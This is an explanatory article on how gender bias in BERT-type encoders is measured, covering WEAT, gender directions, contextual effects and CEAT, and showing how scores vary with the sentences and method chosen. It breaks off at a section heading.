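# Why measured gender bias in BERT and similar models depends on sentence context and on the evaluation method

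## What does it mean to measure gender bias in BERT?

BERT is a language model that Google researchers released in 2018. For each word in a text, it produces a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Developers build search engines, document classifiers and content filters on models of this kind, called encoders. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, and its numbers reflect many of the associations in those texts, including those that link some occupations with women and others with men.

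Since about 2019, researchers have published a range of tests that score these gender associations, but the scores are hard to compare. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) surveyed the tests then in use and found that many are incompatible with one another, and that the results depend heavily on which sentence frames, word lists and vectors a tester picks. This is partly because of how BERT works and partly because such tests were first developed for older, simpler models.

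### From a sentence to vectors and probabilities

BERT first cuts a text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave the model a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and put a special token, [CLS], in front of every input. Each token starts as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of a pair. At this stage, the token vector for "nurse" is the same in every text.

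The model's layers then change each token's vector. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of all tokens in the input, to its left and right. After the last layer, "nurse" in "The nurse adjusted his tie" has a different vector from "nurse" in "The nurses' union called a strike, and one nurse spoke". The vector a word receives in a particular sentence is its contextual vector, and a model that produces such vectors is a contextual encoder.

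The [CLS] token passes through the same layers, and developers often use its final vector to represent the whole sentence. The other common choice is to average the vectors of the individual tokens, as the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the [CLS] vector does not meaningfully represent a sentence until the model has been trained further for a task, but some bias tests use it without that training.

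BERT learned its vectors from two training tasks on about 3.3 billion words of text. In the main task, the training program picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of them with a [MASK] token. The model predicts the original tokens by turning the final vector at each chosen position into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. In the second task, the model uses the [CLS] vector to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text.

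The masked-word exercise is the simplest way to see a gender association. When Delobelle and colleagues gave the original BERT the sentence "[MASK] is a doctor.", it assigned "He" a probability of 62% and "She" 32%. These probabilities reflect both what the model associates with doctors and how readily it starts any sentence with "He", and separating the two takes some care.

### Encoders in current use

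Chatbots use a different kind of model, a decoder, which predicts each word from only the words before it. Encoders are still used for tasks that don't involve generating text. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, list semantic search, classification, detecting toxic prompts and retrieving documents for a chatbot to draw on. Encoders are attractive for these tasks because they can process a large collection of documents with modest computing power. Warner and colleagues also noted, with some surprise, that many of these systems still used the original BERT.

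Download figures support this. In a count posted in October 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, text encoders made up more than 45% of downloads from the fifty most downloaded publishers, and decoders made up 9.5% (Hugging Face, 2025). BERT accounted for 64% of downloads from Google. In 2026, one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded about 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to theCUBE Research. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because an automated system can fetch the same file many times and the counts leave out models available only through a company's private service.

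Researchers are still releasing new encoders. Warner and colleagues introduced ModernBERT, which accepts texts of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for BERT. *NeoBERT* (Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) offered a 250-million-parameter model as a drop-in replacement for older ones, and *EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) introduced a multilingual family. *NeoMME* (2026) describes the Ettin models, which are encoders and decoders trained on the same data with matched designs. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders did better at generation.

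These models differ from BERT in ways that matter for bias testing. Warner and colleagues dropped the task that trained BERT's [CLS] vector, so a test that uses this vector in ModernBERT is using one that was trained differently. Park, Lee and Kang (2026) found in *UltraBERT* that the share of words hidden during training affects how many dimensions of the vector space an encoder actually uses, which could affect any measure based on the angles between vectors. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) builds on an alternative training task, replaced-token detection, in which the model only has to flag which tokens in a text are substitutes. An encoder trained on this task alone outputs one yes-or-no judgement per token, so it does not provide the word probabilities that a masked-word test needs.

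Bias researchers have been slower to switch to newer encoders. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) still studied BERT and three of its early relatives, ALBERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Most of what is known about gender bias in encoders concerns these older models.

### What counts as gender bias

In this literature, gender bias means a systematic association between gender and words that do not themselves imply a gender, such as occupations, school subjects or character traits. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes gender-specific words like "brother" or "businesswoman", which should lie closer to one gender, from gender-neutral words like "nurse", which should not. In that paper, the evidence of bias is that "nurse" is not equally distant from "woman" and "man". Its closeness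 to "woman" is not enough to show bias, because nurses and women are both human beings and "nurse" lies fairly close to "man" as well.

The definition is statistical and covers very different kinds of association. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, measured how strongly the vectors of fifty occupation words leaned towards female words, and compared the results with the share of women in each occupation in the 2015 US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90, which suggests that much of what these tests measure reflects fairly accurately who does which job. Caliskan and colleagues call such associations "veridical" and still count them as biases.

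Whether an association causes harm depends on how people use the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine someone searching for a computer science student at a university where the students' pages are identical except for the names. If the vector for "John" is closer to computing terms than the vector for "Mary", a search engine that uses the vectors will rank John's page higher. Even if the association matches labour statistics, it doesn't justify the ranking, because John and Mary are both computer science students.

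Most tests treat gender as binary. Bolukbasi and colleagues state that they study female-male bias. Caliskan and colleagues compare a list of eight male words ("male", "man", "boy", "brother", "he", "him", "his", "son") with a list of eight female ones, using a formula that allows only two groups. Neither list includes singular "they", so the test cannot measure how a model treats people who use it.

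The definition also suits English better than many other languages. In languages with grammatical gender, a link between a job title and a gender may simply reflect grammar. Delobelle and colleagues cite a German version of one masked-word test on which male and female professions scored almost the same, probably because of the language's gender system. Dutch falls between English and German. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) describe in *Is She Even Relevant?* how historically male Dutch job titles are increasingly used as generic terms while separate female forms survive, which makes it harder to say what a neutral vector for such a title would look like.

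### The gender direction

The first measurements used static embeddings. A static embedding such as word2vec or GloVe gives each word in its vocabulary one fixed vector, usually of about 300 numbers, and works like a dictionary: a program looks up "nurse" and gets the same vector every time. Words that occur in similar surroundings get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

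cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Word vectors can capture gender associations that simple counts of how often words occur together get wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues give the example of "male nurse", which is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse" because writers mention a nurse's gender when it surprises them and otherwise leave it out. A simple count would therefore associate nursing with men. The vectors draw on much wider patterns of use and place "nurse" nearer to the female words.

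To measure this, they looked for a single direction in the space that stands for gender. They took ten pairs of words, among them she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel. "Man", for instance, is also an exclamation and a verb. But a principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, showed one direction that accounted for most of the variation. They called it the gender direction, g, and defined the direct bias of an embedding over a set N of gender-neutral words as

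DirectBias = (1 / |N|) × the sum over all w in N of |cos(w, g)|^c

where the exponent c sets how strictly to count small deviations. With c = 1 the formula gives the average size of the cosine between a neutral word and the gender direction. For 327 occupation words in a word2vec embedding of Google News articles, the result was 0.08.

Bolukbasi and colleagues read this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but the figure alone does not strongly support that. Two random directions in a 300-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05, so 0.08 is not far above chance. The ranking of the occupations is more persuasive. Words at the female end of the line from "she" to "he" included "homemaker", "nurse", "receptionist" and "librarian", and those at the male end included "maestro", "skipper", "philosopher" and "captain". The positions correlated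 at 0.51 with US crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypical each occupation was. They also correlated at 0.81 with the positions of the same words in a GloVe embedding of web text, so the pattern did not come from one corpus or one algorithm.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues did without a gender direction. Their starting point was the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words from paired categories. The counterpart for vectors is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as science words and arts words, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female words. The association of a single target word w is

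s(w, A, B) = (mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B)

It is positive when the word lies closer to A and negative when it lies closer to B. The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

This example uses invented two-entry vectors to keep the arithmetic simple. The only attribute words are "he", with vector (1, 0), and "she", with vector (0, 1). The targets are two science words and two arts words.

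| Target word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | Association s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| chemistry | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | +0.68 |
| poetry | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| dance | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The mean association is 0.44 for the science words and −0.44 for the arts words. Dividing the difference, 0.88, by the standard deviation of the four associations, 0.50, gives a d of 1.76. The maximum d is 2, which occurs when all the words within each set have the same association and the two sets differ.

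Dividing by the standard deviation makes d a measure of how cleanly the two sets separate, not of how large the associations are. If all four associations in the table were ten times smaller, d would still be 1.76. With only one word in each set, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference between the two words' associations.

A large d can also arise from a chance arrangement of the vectors, so WEAT includes a permutation test, as *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains. The test divides the pooled target words into two equal sets in every possible way and checks how often a division gives a difference at least as large as the real one. The four words in the table allow six divisions. The real one gives the largest difference, so a random division would match it one time in six (p = 0.17), and the result is not statistically significant despite the high d. With eight words per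 set there are 12,870 divisions, and much smaller p-values become possible.

Caliskan and colleagues used eight words per set in their gender tests, which they ran on GloVe vectors trained on a web crawl of 840 billion tokens. Male names were more strongly associated with career words and female names with family words (d = 1.81). With male and female words as attributes, d was 1.06 for mathematics against the arts and 1.24 for science against the arts. All three results are in the same direction as those from human subjects. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the effect sizes are not comparable with those from people, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words.

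When they repeated all their tests on word2vec vectors, the effects were again large and significant, and the gender associations of occupation words correlated at 0.88 between the two embeddings. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises taking WEAT results with caution because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. Still, anyone who ran the test with a published static embedding and word list could expect to reproduce the published score.

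### One word, many vectors

The WEAT formula requires a single vector for a word such as "chemistry", but a contextual encoder like BERT produces a different one for each sentence that contains the word.

Static embeddings hid this difficulty because they give each word a single vector for all its uses. The name "Will", for example, shares a vector with the ordinary word. When Caliskan and colleagues tested first names used by both men and women, they therefore dropped the 20% whose vectors were least typical of names. An encoder like BERT represents each use separately, so the tester has to decide which uses to measure.

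The choice of sentence can change the score a lot. Suppose a different sentence changes the vector of "chemistry" in the table from (0.96, 0.28) to (0.28, 0.96), while the other three words' vectors stay the same. Then d drops from 1.76 to 0.54, even though the model, the word lists and the formula are unchanged.

To adapt WEAT to BERT, researchers had to choose which sentences to use and which vector to take from each. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts the words into short, bland sentences and uses BERT's [CLS] vector, while the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) takes sentences from Reddit and uses the vector of the word itself. The gender direction needs similar adjustments. Bolukbasi and colleagues had needed ten pairs of words to find it, but Klein and colleagues, working with a Dutch BERT, collected thousands of contextual vectors of gendered words from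 a large corpus and fitted a boundary between the female and male ones. Cosines are also less reliable for contextual vectors, which tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy.

### Four families of measure

Other researchers left WEAT behind and looked for bias in different outputs of the model. The measures now in use fall into four families.

- Vector association tests, such as SEAT and CEAT, compare the cosines between sets of contextual vectors.
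- Masked-word tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to words such as "he" and "she" in a template, a sentence frame with a slot, for example "[MASK] is a nurse".
- Sentence-pair tests check which of two nearly identical sentences, one stereotypical and one not, the model finds more probable.
- Task tests examine the decisions of a finished system built on the encoder.

The first three families are intrinsic measures, which the tester takes from the model's own vectors or word predictions. Task tests are extrinsic measures. For these, a developer first fine-tunes the model by adding a small output layer to the encoder and continuing training on labelled examples of the task. The tester then compares how well the fine-tuned model works for women and for men.

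Delobelle and colleagues describe two widely used extrinsic tests. In BiasInBios, a classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, and the bias score is the difference between the sexes in how often it recognises a profession correctly. WinoBias tests coreference, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. One of its sentences is "The janitor reprimanded the accountant because he got less allowance", and another version replaces "he" with "she". The pronoun refers to the janitor in both, and an unbiased system should resolve both equally well.

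An extrinsic score comes closer to what users of a system experience, but it does not isolate the encoder. The labelled examples, such as the biographies, have their own biases, which mix with any already in the model. Fine-tuning as Devlin and colleagues designed it also adjusts every parameter of BERT, so the finished system bases its decisions on vectors that are not quite the same as those measured beforehand.

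## How does the surrounding sentence change a word's gender association?

BERT starts with the same vector for "nurse" in "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse", but ends with a different one in each sentence. The pronoun must account for the whole difference, because nothing else in the input changes. Researchers have used pairs like this to test whether the occupation word's vector encodes the pronoun's gender, and whether that gender outweighs the word's existing gender association.

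### How self-attention passes gender between words

Self-attention is the only part of BERT in which tokens exchange information. In each layer, the model computes three vectors from every token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. To update "nurse", it multiplies the query of "nurse" with the key of every token in the sentence and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted values to the vector that "nurse" already had:

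new vector of "nurse" = old vector + (weight of "he" × value of "he") + (weight of "is" × value of "is") + …

BERT runs several of these calculations in parallel in each layer. A small network then processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats both steps.

As an invented example, suppose each vector has two entries, one for gender (positive for male, negative for female) and one for medical work. "Nurse" starts at (−0.4, 0.9), on the female side. The value vector is (0.8, 0) for "he" and (−0.8, 0) for "she". If the pronoun gets an attention weight of 0.25 and the other tokens contribute nothing, "nurse" moves to (−0.2, 0.9) after "he" and to (−0.6, 0.9) after "she". Each pronoun shifts "nurse" toward its own gender, but "he" would need a weight above 0.5 to move it to the male side.

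*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a generative model predicts "her" in a text about a princess. An attention component in layer 3 appears to carry "femaleness" from the position of "princess" to the position where the model predicts the pronoun. Removing that component changes the top prediction to "his". The parts of the layer that route this information are active on almost every token, so the model seems to transfer gender through a general mechanism for copying from the previous token.

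It is harder to say how much of a word's original vector survives this mixing. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) defines a context-mixing ratio, which is the size of the other tokens' contribution divided by the sum of that size and the size of the token's own contribution. Earlier work had assumed a ratio of about one half. Using a different method, *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) puts the median contribution of a token's own input at 30.6% after the first layer and reports strong mixing from the third layer on. Even so, one can often tell which word a mixed vector belongs to.

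### How similar a word stays to itself

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes between sentences. The sentences came from a public test collection in which the same words recur in different settings. "Dog", for example, occurs in one sentence about an animal running along a road and in another about an animal with bacon on its back. For a word w that occurs in n sentences, its self-similarity in a given layer is the average cosine over all pairs of sentences:

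SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) × the sum over all j ≠ k of cos(w in sentence j, w in sentence k)

A static embedding would score 1 for every word. Scores for contextual vectors need a correction because even unrelated words have fairly high cosines in these models (the anisotropy mentioned earlier). Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen words in the same layer. If the vectors of "dog" have an average cosine of 0.7 and those of random words average 0.4, the adjusted self-similarity is 0.3.

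Ethayarajh compared BERT with GPT-2, a generative model, and ELMo, an earlier contextual model. In all three, adjusted self-similarity was lower on average in higher layers, so vectors from the top of the model tend to depend most on the choice of sentence. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarities, although they do not have several distinct meanings. Ethayarajh concluded that a word's vectors vary more because of the variety of contexts it appears in than because of its number of senses. Testers therefore can't avoid the effect of context by choosing occupation words with only one meaning.

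Ethayarajh also calculated how well a single static vector could represent all of a word's contextual vectors. After the correction for anisotropy, the best static vector explained less than 5% of their variance on average, in every layer of every model. Vectors of the same word were still more similar to each other than vectors of different words, and static vectors that Ethayarajh extracted from BERT's first layer did better than GloVe on most of the standard word-vector benchmarks.

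None of these measurements involves gender. The vector for "nurse" may change a great deal with a sentence's topic or grammar yet stay just as close to the female words. To find out whether context changes a word's gender association, researchers had to measure how far its vector moves along a gender direction.

### Early projection studies on ELMo

The first such studies, in 2019, used ELMo, which processes sentences with bidirectional recurrent networks and has no self-attention. In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) took 400 sentences containing a gendered word, swapped the gender (such as "he" for "she"), and computed how the vector of the occupation word changed. These changes had two main directions, whereas static GloVe vectors had shown only one. The first separated male contexts from female ones, and the second grouped the occupations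 themselves, with "lawyer" and "developer" at one end and "cashier" and "nurse" at the other.

They then trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from the vector of the occupation word alone, in sentences like "the engineer went back to her home". It was right for 95.1% of the male cases and 80.6% of the female ones, so ELMo copies gender from the sentence into the occupation vector. Zhao and colleagues interpreted the gap to mean that ELMo represents male gender more accurately. This is possible, but a classifier that tends to predict "male" in doubtful cases would produce the same pattern, and the test set was small (62 sentences before the researchers added gender-swapped copies).

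ELMo's training text gives some reason to expect a lean towards male. It contains 5.3 million male pronouns and 1.6 million female ones. Even stereotypically female occupations occur with male pronouns more than twice as often as with female ones (81,000 times versus 36,000).

Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, applied several older measures to ELMo and got conflicting results. ELMo looks less biased than static vectors on two of them. The direct bias of occupation words was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for word2vec, and automatically sorting stereotyped words into two clusters matched their gender 70.1% of the time, compared with 99.9% for static vectors. But a classifier could still predict a word's stereotypical gender with 85.6% accuracy. The share of female-stereotyped occupations among an occupation's nearest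 neighbours also correlated with its original bias at 0.89, more strongly than the 0.774 for static vectors.

The drop in direct bias is also less informative because some of it comes from the larger number of dimensions. ELMo's standard vectors have 1,024 entries and word2vec's have 300, a difference that alone roughly halves the score expected by chance, to about 0.025. Both models score above chance.

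The vectors for "he" and "she" also change from sentence to sentence, so there may be no single gender direction to project onto. Katsarou, Rodríguez-Gálvez and Shanahan (2022), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Contextualized Embeddings*, checked this in the encoder half of T5, a model that turns one text into another. Across 149 sentences, the angle between "he" and "she" averaged 0.68 radians with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the distance between them was similarly steady. They took this as a hint that a stable direction exists, averaged the differences between the two vectors, and reported 149 gender scores for each occupation instead of one. The steady angle and distance are weak evidence, because two vectors can keep both while the direction from one to the other changes.

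### A Dutch BERT and explicit male and female subjects

Klein and colleagues tested whether an explicit subject can override a stereotype in the occupation vector. They trained a BERT model from scratch on about 26 million words from 508 Dutch books, less than 1% of the text used to train the original BERT, and saved copies of the model during training.

To find the gender direction, the researchers collected about 10,000 contextual vectors of words such as "vader" (father) and "moeder" (mother), with at most 200 per word. They left out "zij" because it means both "she" and "they". They then used a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two groups of points, to separate the male vectors from the female ones. The gender direction w is perpendicular to this boundary. They tested each classifier on words that were not in its training data. Accuracy started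 at chance, passed 68% by the end of the second pass through the books and levelled off just above 92% after about the twentieth.

No single entry of the vector was responsible. The best one reached 77% accuracy on its own, but removing it hardly changed the overall accuracy. Many entries helped to identify male words, while only a few identified female words well. Klein and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model encodes male as the default and female as something more specific.

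They then built 5,148 sentences of the form "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and took the final-layer vector x of the occupation word. The score is the dot product of w and x, and a positive score counts as a prediction of male, a negative one as female. A sentence is stereotypical if its subject has the same gender as most people in that occupation, according to Dutch labour statistics. Many Dutch occupations also have a form with a female suffix, such as "verpleegster" beside the unmarked "verpleger" (nurse). They tested the suffixed forms only with female subjects.

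| Sentences | Occupation vector on the subject's side |
|---|---|
| All stereotypical | 82.5% |
| All anti-stereotypical | 43.7% |
| Male subject, stereotypical | 93% |
| Male subject, anti-stereotypical | 40% |
| Female subject, stereotypical, female suffix | 97% |
| Female subject, anti-stereotypical, female suffix | 83% |
| Female subject, stereotypical, unmarked form | 60% |
| Female subject, anti-stereotypical, unmarked form | 9% |

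The unmarked forms are the most informative because they appear after both male and female subjects. Changing the subject's gender barely changed how often their vectors fell on the female side. For stereotypically female occupations, the share was 60% after both male and female subjects. For stereotypically male occupations, it was 7% after male subjects and 9% after female ones. If the vector always followed the subject, the share would be 0% after male subjects and 100% after female ones.

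The high scores for suffixed forms are not evidence that the model uses the subject. "Directrice" (female director) has a female ending regardless of the rest of the sentence, so without male subjects for comparison, the ending alone could explain the result. Klein and colleagues draw the same conclusion and point to a similar effect of female endings in German.

### Gender from the sentence and gender from training

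A gender score can reflect both information the model copied correctly from the sentence, such as the gender of "she" in "She is a plumber", and an association it stored during training, such as the link between plumbers and men. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, call the first factual gender and the second gender bias. A model that handled context perfectly would produce strongly gendered occupation vectors after "he" and "she", and a test that did not separate factual gender from bias would count that as bias.

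The two signals also move a score in different directions. Klein and colleagues use the definition of bias from *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025), which is the "tendency of models to default to learned statistical associations" when the sentence states the gender. By this definition, a model is biased if its vector for "plumber" in "She is a plumber" is not female enough. WEAT and direct bias, by contrast, count any gender lean in an occupation vector as bias.

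Limisiewicz and Mareček tried to separate the signal of a pronoun's gender from that of a noun's gender stereotype in two English BERT models and one ELECTRA model. In one half of the experiment, they hid the noun in sentences like "[MASK] examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring" and trained a probe, a simple model that predicts a property from a vector, to recover the pronoun's gender from the vector at the hidden position. The probe's predictions in the top layer correlated with the true gender at 0.93 to 0.95. In the other half, they hid the pronoun and recovered the stereotype of a visible noun, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 for the two BERT models but only 0.45 for ELECTRA.

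The stereotype and factual gender signals were only partly separable. When Limisiewicz and Mareček removed the stereotype dimensions from the top layer of the smaller BERT, the mean squared bias of gender-neutral nouns fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The gender signal of words like "king", which should keep it, also fell, from 6.2 to 2.9. Sparing the dimensions that mattered more for factual gender kept that signal at 3.8 but left slightly more bias in the neutral nouns (0.18).

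These results show that information about a pronoun's gender very reliably reaches the position of the occupation word, at least when that word is hidden. English encoders also use this information in their predictions. In *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) gave models an introduction such as "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full", followed by a second sentence about the accountant with the pronoun missing. The models had to choose among forms of "he", "she", "they" and "xe". RoBERTa-base chose correctly 86% of the time and MosaicBERT up to 95%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

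Stored associations affected the models' answers again when the text became more complicated. When Gautam and colleagues added one sentence about another person who used a different pronoun, every model became less accurate. With more such sentences, the encoders recovered somewhat, but in a growing share of their remaining errors, the model chose the pronoun it would have predicted without any context. In BERT-large, this became the most common type of error once there were two or more added sentences.

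Translation models do much worse. Manna and colleagues tested three English-to-Italian systems on pairs of sentences that differed only in using "he" or "she", where the Italian job title has to show the gender. The systems got both sentences right in only 6%, 30% and 38% of pairs. With anti-stereotypical sentences, accuracy was 59% to 72% for men and 9% to 36% for women. The task is harder than the Dutch one because each sentence mentions two people and the system has to identify which one the pronoun refers to.

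The Dutch and English results may be compatible. In the pronoun task, a model can succeed by repeating the first pronoun in the text, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. The model can keep the gender in the vector of "her" and retrieve it through self-attention when filling the gap, without also encoding it in the vector of "accountant". An application that uses the whole sentence could then get the gender right, while one that uses only the occupation vector would reproduce the stereotype.

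### What one gender direction can miss

Klein and colleagues scored only which side of the line each vector fell on. A test of this kind would record no change in the invented example above, where "nurse" moved from −0.6 after "she" to −0.2 after "he". Their results show that the subject rarely moves an occupation across the line, but it may still move the occupation closer to the line. The line's position is also uncertain. The classifier's boundary includes a constant term that their definition of the score omits, so a score of zero may not be the exact midpoint between male and female words. Any offset would look like a general lean towards one gender.

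The direction may be the wrong one for detecting gender that comes from the sentence. Klein and colleagues learned it from words that are male or female by definition, such as "father" and "mother". Zhao and colleagues used occupation words in gender-swapped sentences and found that gender from the context and gender attached to the word lay along separate directions. If the same is true of the Dutch model, "She is a plumber" could clearly shift the vector for "plumber", but along a direction the classifier never learned. Training a classifier on occupation vectors from sentences with subjects whose gender is known, as Zhao and colleagues did for ELMo, would show whether this happens.

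Using the final layer could also hide part of the effect. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained their own models on BERT's masked-word task and estimated how much each layer's vectors reveal about the input word. The amount fell through the lower layers, as the vectors took in context, and rose again in the top two. Voita and colleagues attribute the rise to the training task, which uses the final vector at each position to predict the word there. If the Dutch BERT does the same, its final vector for "loodgieter" encodes the word itself more strongly than a middle-layer vector does, perhaps with its usual associations, and a middle layer might show more of the subject's gender. Klein and colleagues list the reliance on the final layer among their limitations and recommend a layer-by-layer analysis.

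They also acknowledge that their direction mixes grammatical form with stereotype. The suffix in "verpleegster" and the fact that most nurses are women both push the vector to the female side, and a single score cannot separate the two effects. In Spanish and French, researchers can estimate a purely grammatical direction from nouns for objects, which are masculine or feminine without referring to men or women. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, did this with almost 6,000 nouns per language in four BERT-type encoders. Short, neutral templates gave a cleaner direction than sentences from Wikipedia. Subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one worked better than a support vector machine, the method used for the Dutch model.

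This method does not work for Dutch, which does not systematically mark nouns for objects as masculine or feminine. Klein and colleagues propose using invented job titles instead, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice". Nobody holds these jobs, so any difference between the two words' vectors would have to come from the ending.

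## How much does a bias score vary across naturally occurring sentences?

Klein and colleagues scored occupation words in one short frame, "She is a plumber", but people write about plumbers in many other ways. To account for this variety, Guo and Caliskan (2021), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, treat a bias score as a distribution. Their test, CEAT, computes thousands of WEAT effect sizes for the same word lists, each from a different selection of Reddit sentences. On this view, a score from a few templates is one draw from a distribution, and other templates could have given a different score.

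### How CEAT draws and pools its scores

The career/family test has 32 words: eight male names, eight female names, eight career words and eight family words. To run it on BERT, a tester takes these steps:

1. Collect Reddit comments that contain each word.
2. Run the comments through BERT and keep the test word's vector from each one.
3. Pick one vector at random for each of the 32 words.
4. Compute the effect size d from these vectors with the ordinary WEAT formula.
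5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 10,000 effect sizes, reusing a word's vectors only if it has fewer than 10,000 of them.
6. Pool the effect sizes into one combined score.

In a small example from Guo and Caliskan, a test has four sets of five words and each word occurs in two sentences. The vectors can then combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways, each of which gives a score. With 10,000 sentences for each of 32 words, the number is 10¹²⁸. That is too many scores to compute, but a random sample is enough to estimate their average. When Guo and Caliskan used 1,000 draws instead of 10,000, none of BERT's three gender results changed by more than 0.01.

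According to *Mind Your Bias* (Husse and Spitz, 2022), a study that re-implemented CEAT and three similar tests, the original CEAT keeps only four words of each sentence on either side of the test word. If the test word is "chemistry" in "My sister said she had always wanted to study chemistry at a good university", BERT would receive only "always wanted to study chemistry at a good university", which omits "sister" and "she", the two words that reveal the student's gender.

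For the last step, Guo and Caliskan use a random-effects model. Medical researchers use such models to combine studies whose true effects may differ, for instance because the patients differed. Each draw of sentences takes the place of a study:

combined effect size = (sum of vᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of vᵢ), with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

Here dᵢ is the effect size from draw i, Vᵢ is the variance within that draw, and σ² is the variance between draws. A draw with a larger Vᵢ gets a smaller weight vᵢ. The standard error of the combined score is 1 / √(sum of vᵢ), and the p-value is calculated from the score divided by its standard error.

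### Fresh sentences and a fixed set

Guo and Caliskan ran every test in two ways, with fresh random sentences for each model and with one fixed set of sentences for all models. The fixed set makes the models easier to compare. These are the gender results for BERT, ELMo and two generative models, GPT and GPT-2. A positive score means male terms are closer than female terms to careers, maths or science.

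| Test | Sentences | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career/family | fresh | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Career/family | fixed | 1.31 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Maths/arts | fresh | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Maths/arts | fixed | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Science/arts | fresh | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Science/arts | fixed | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

BERT's career/family and maths/arts scores are about twice as high with fresh sentences as with the fixed set. Its science/arts score changes sign, so BERT associates science slightly more with women in one run and with men in the other. Guo and Caliskan write that the choice between random and fixed sentences led to low variance in the scores, which fits ELMo's career/family result but not BERT's results.

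The random draws can't explain these gaps, because the run with 1,000 draws reproduced the fresh-sentence scores almost exactly. The two procedures must have differed systematically, perhaps in the pool of comments or in how the program processed them. Guo and Caliskan do not discuss the cause.

Husse and Spitz repeated the career/family test on newly sampled Reddit comments and obtained an effect size of 0.35 for BERT, close to the fixed-set score of 0.41 and far from the 0.92 obtained on the earlier Reddit sample. For words that BERT splits into several pieces, they averaged the pieces' vectors, whereas the original test used only the first piece. This made little difference, since the first piece alone gave 0.37. By the usual convention, an effect size above 0.5 is medium and one above 0.8 is large, so BERT's career/family bias is large on one sample of Reddit comments and less than medium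 on the other.

Husse and Spitz describe their CEAT results as only marginally different from the originals and attribute the variation to random sampling. But for GPT-2, the career/family score fell from 0.34 in the original to 0.03 in theirs. That drop is too large to come from sampling 10,000 combinations from the same pool of comments, though a different pool or a different version of the model could produce it.

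### Why the p-values are so small

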